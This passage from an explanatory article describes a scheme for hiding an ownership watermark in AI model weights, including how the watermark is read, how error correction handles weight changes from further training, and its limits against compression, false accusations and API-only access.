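With a million weights, each change is only 0.6% of *σ*. To read a bit, the owner adds up those weights with a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. The hidden changes all add in the same direction, for a total of *Rγ* = 6*σ*√*R*. The original weights mostly cancel out, leaving random variation of about *σ*√*R*, which is about a sixth of the total from the hidden changes.

The researchers also chose changes that further training was unlikely to disturb. Calculating the watermark for one layer took a tenth of a second on an Nvidia A100 chip. They then trained the marked model on another 1.2 million tokens, at several training speeds. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits were wrong, and error correction recovered the whole label.

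The code adds 64 check bits, enough to correct about seven errors. If the company stores only the label and the check bits, 192 bits in all, a 3% error rate means about six errors, so the margin may be small. Heavier training could cause more errors than the code can correct.

Brown and colleagues did not test the watermark against deliberate attempts to remove it. A thief might also damage it unintentionally, because the compression described earlier discards small differences between weights, and the watermark consists of such differences. Repairing the compressed model took a billion tokens of training, about 800 times as many as in the watermark test. That test did not include compression, so it does not show whether the watermark would survive compression and retraining on that scale.

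False matches should be extremely rare, because random bits from an unrelated model have about a 1 in 2<sup>128</sup> chance of producing a particular 128-bit label. However, a dishonest accuser could choose the secret pattern after seeing someone else's model, so that the model appeared to contain any label the accuser wanted. To convince a court, an owner should deposit the pattern and the labels with a third party before any theft.

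The owner also needs access to the suspect's weights. If the thief keeps the model private, or sells only its answers through an API, the owner cannot read the watermark.
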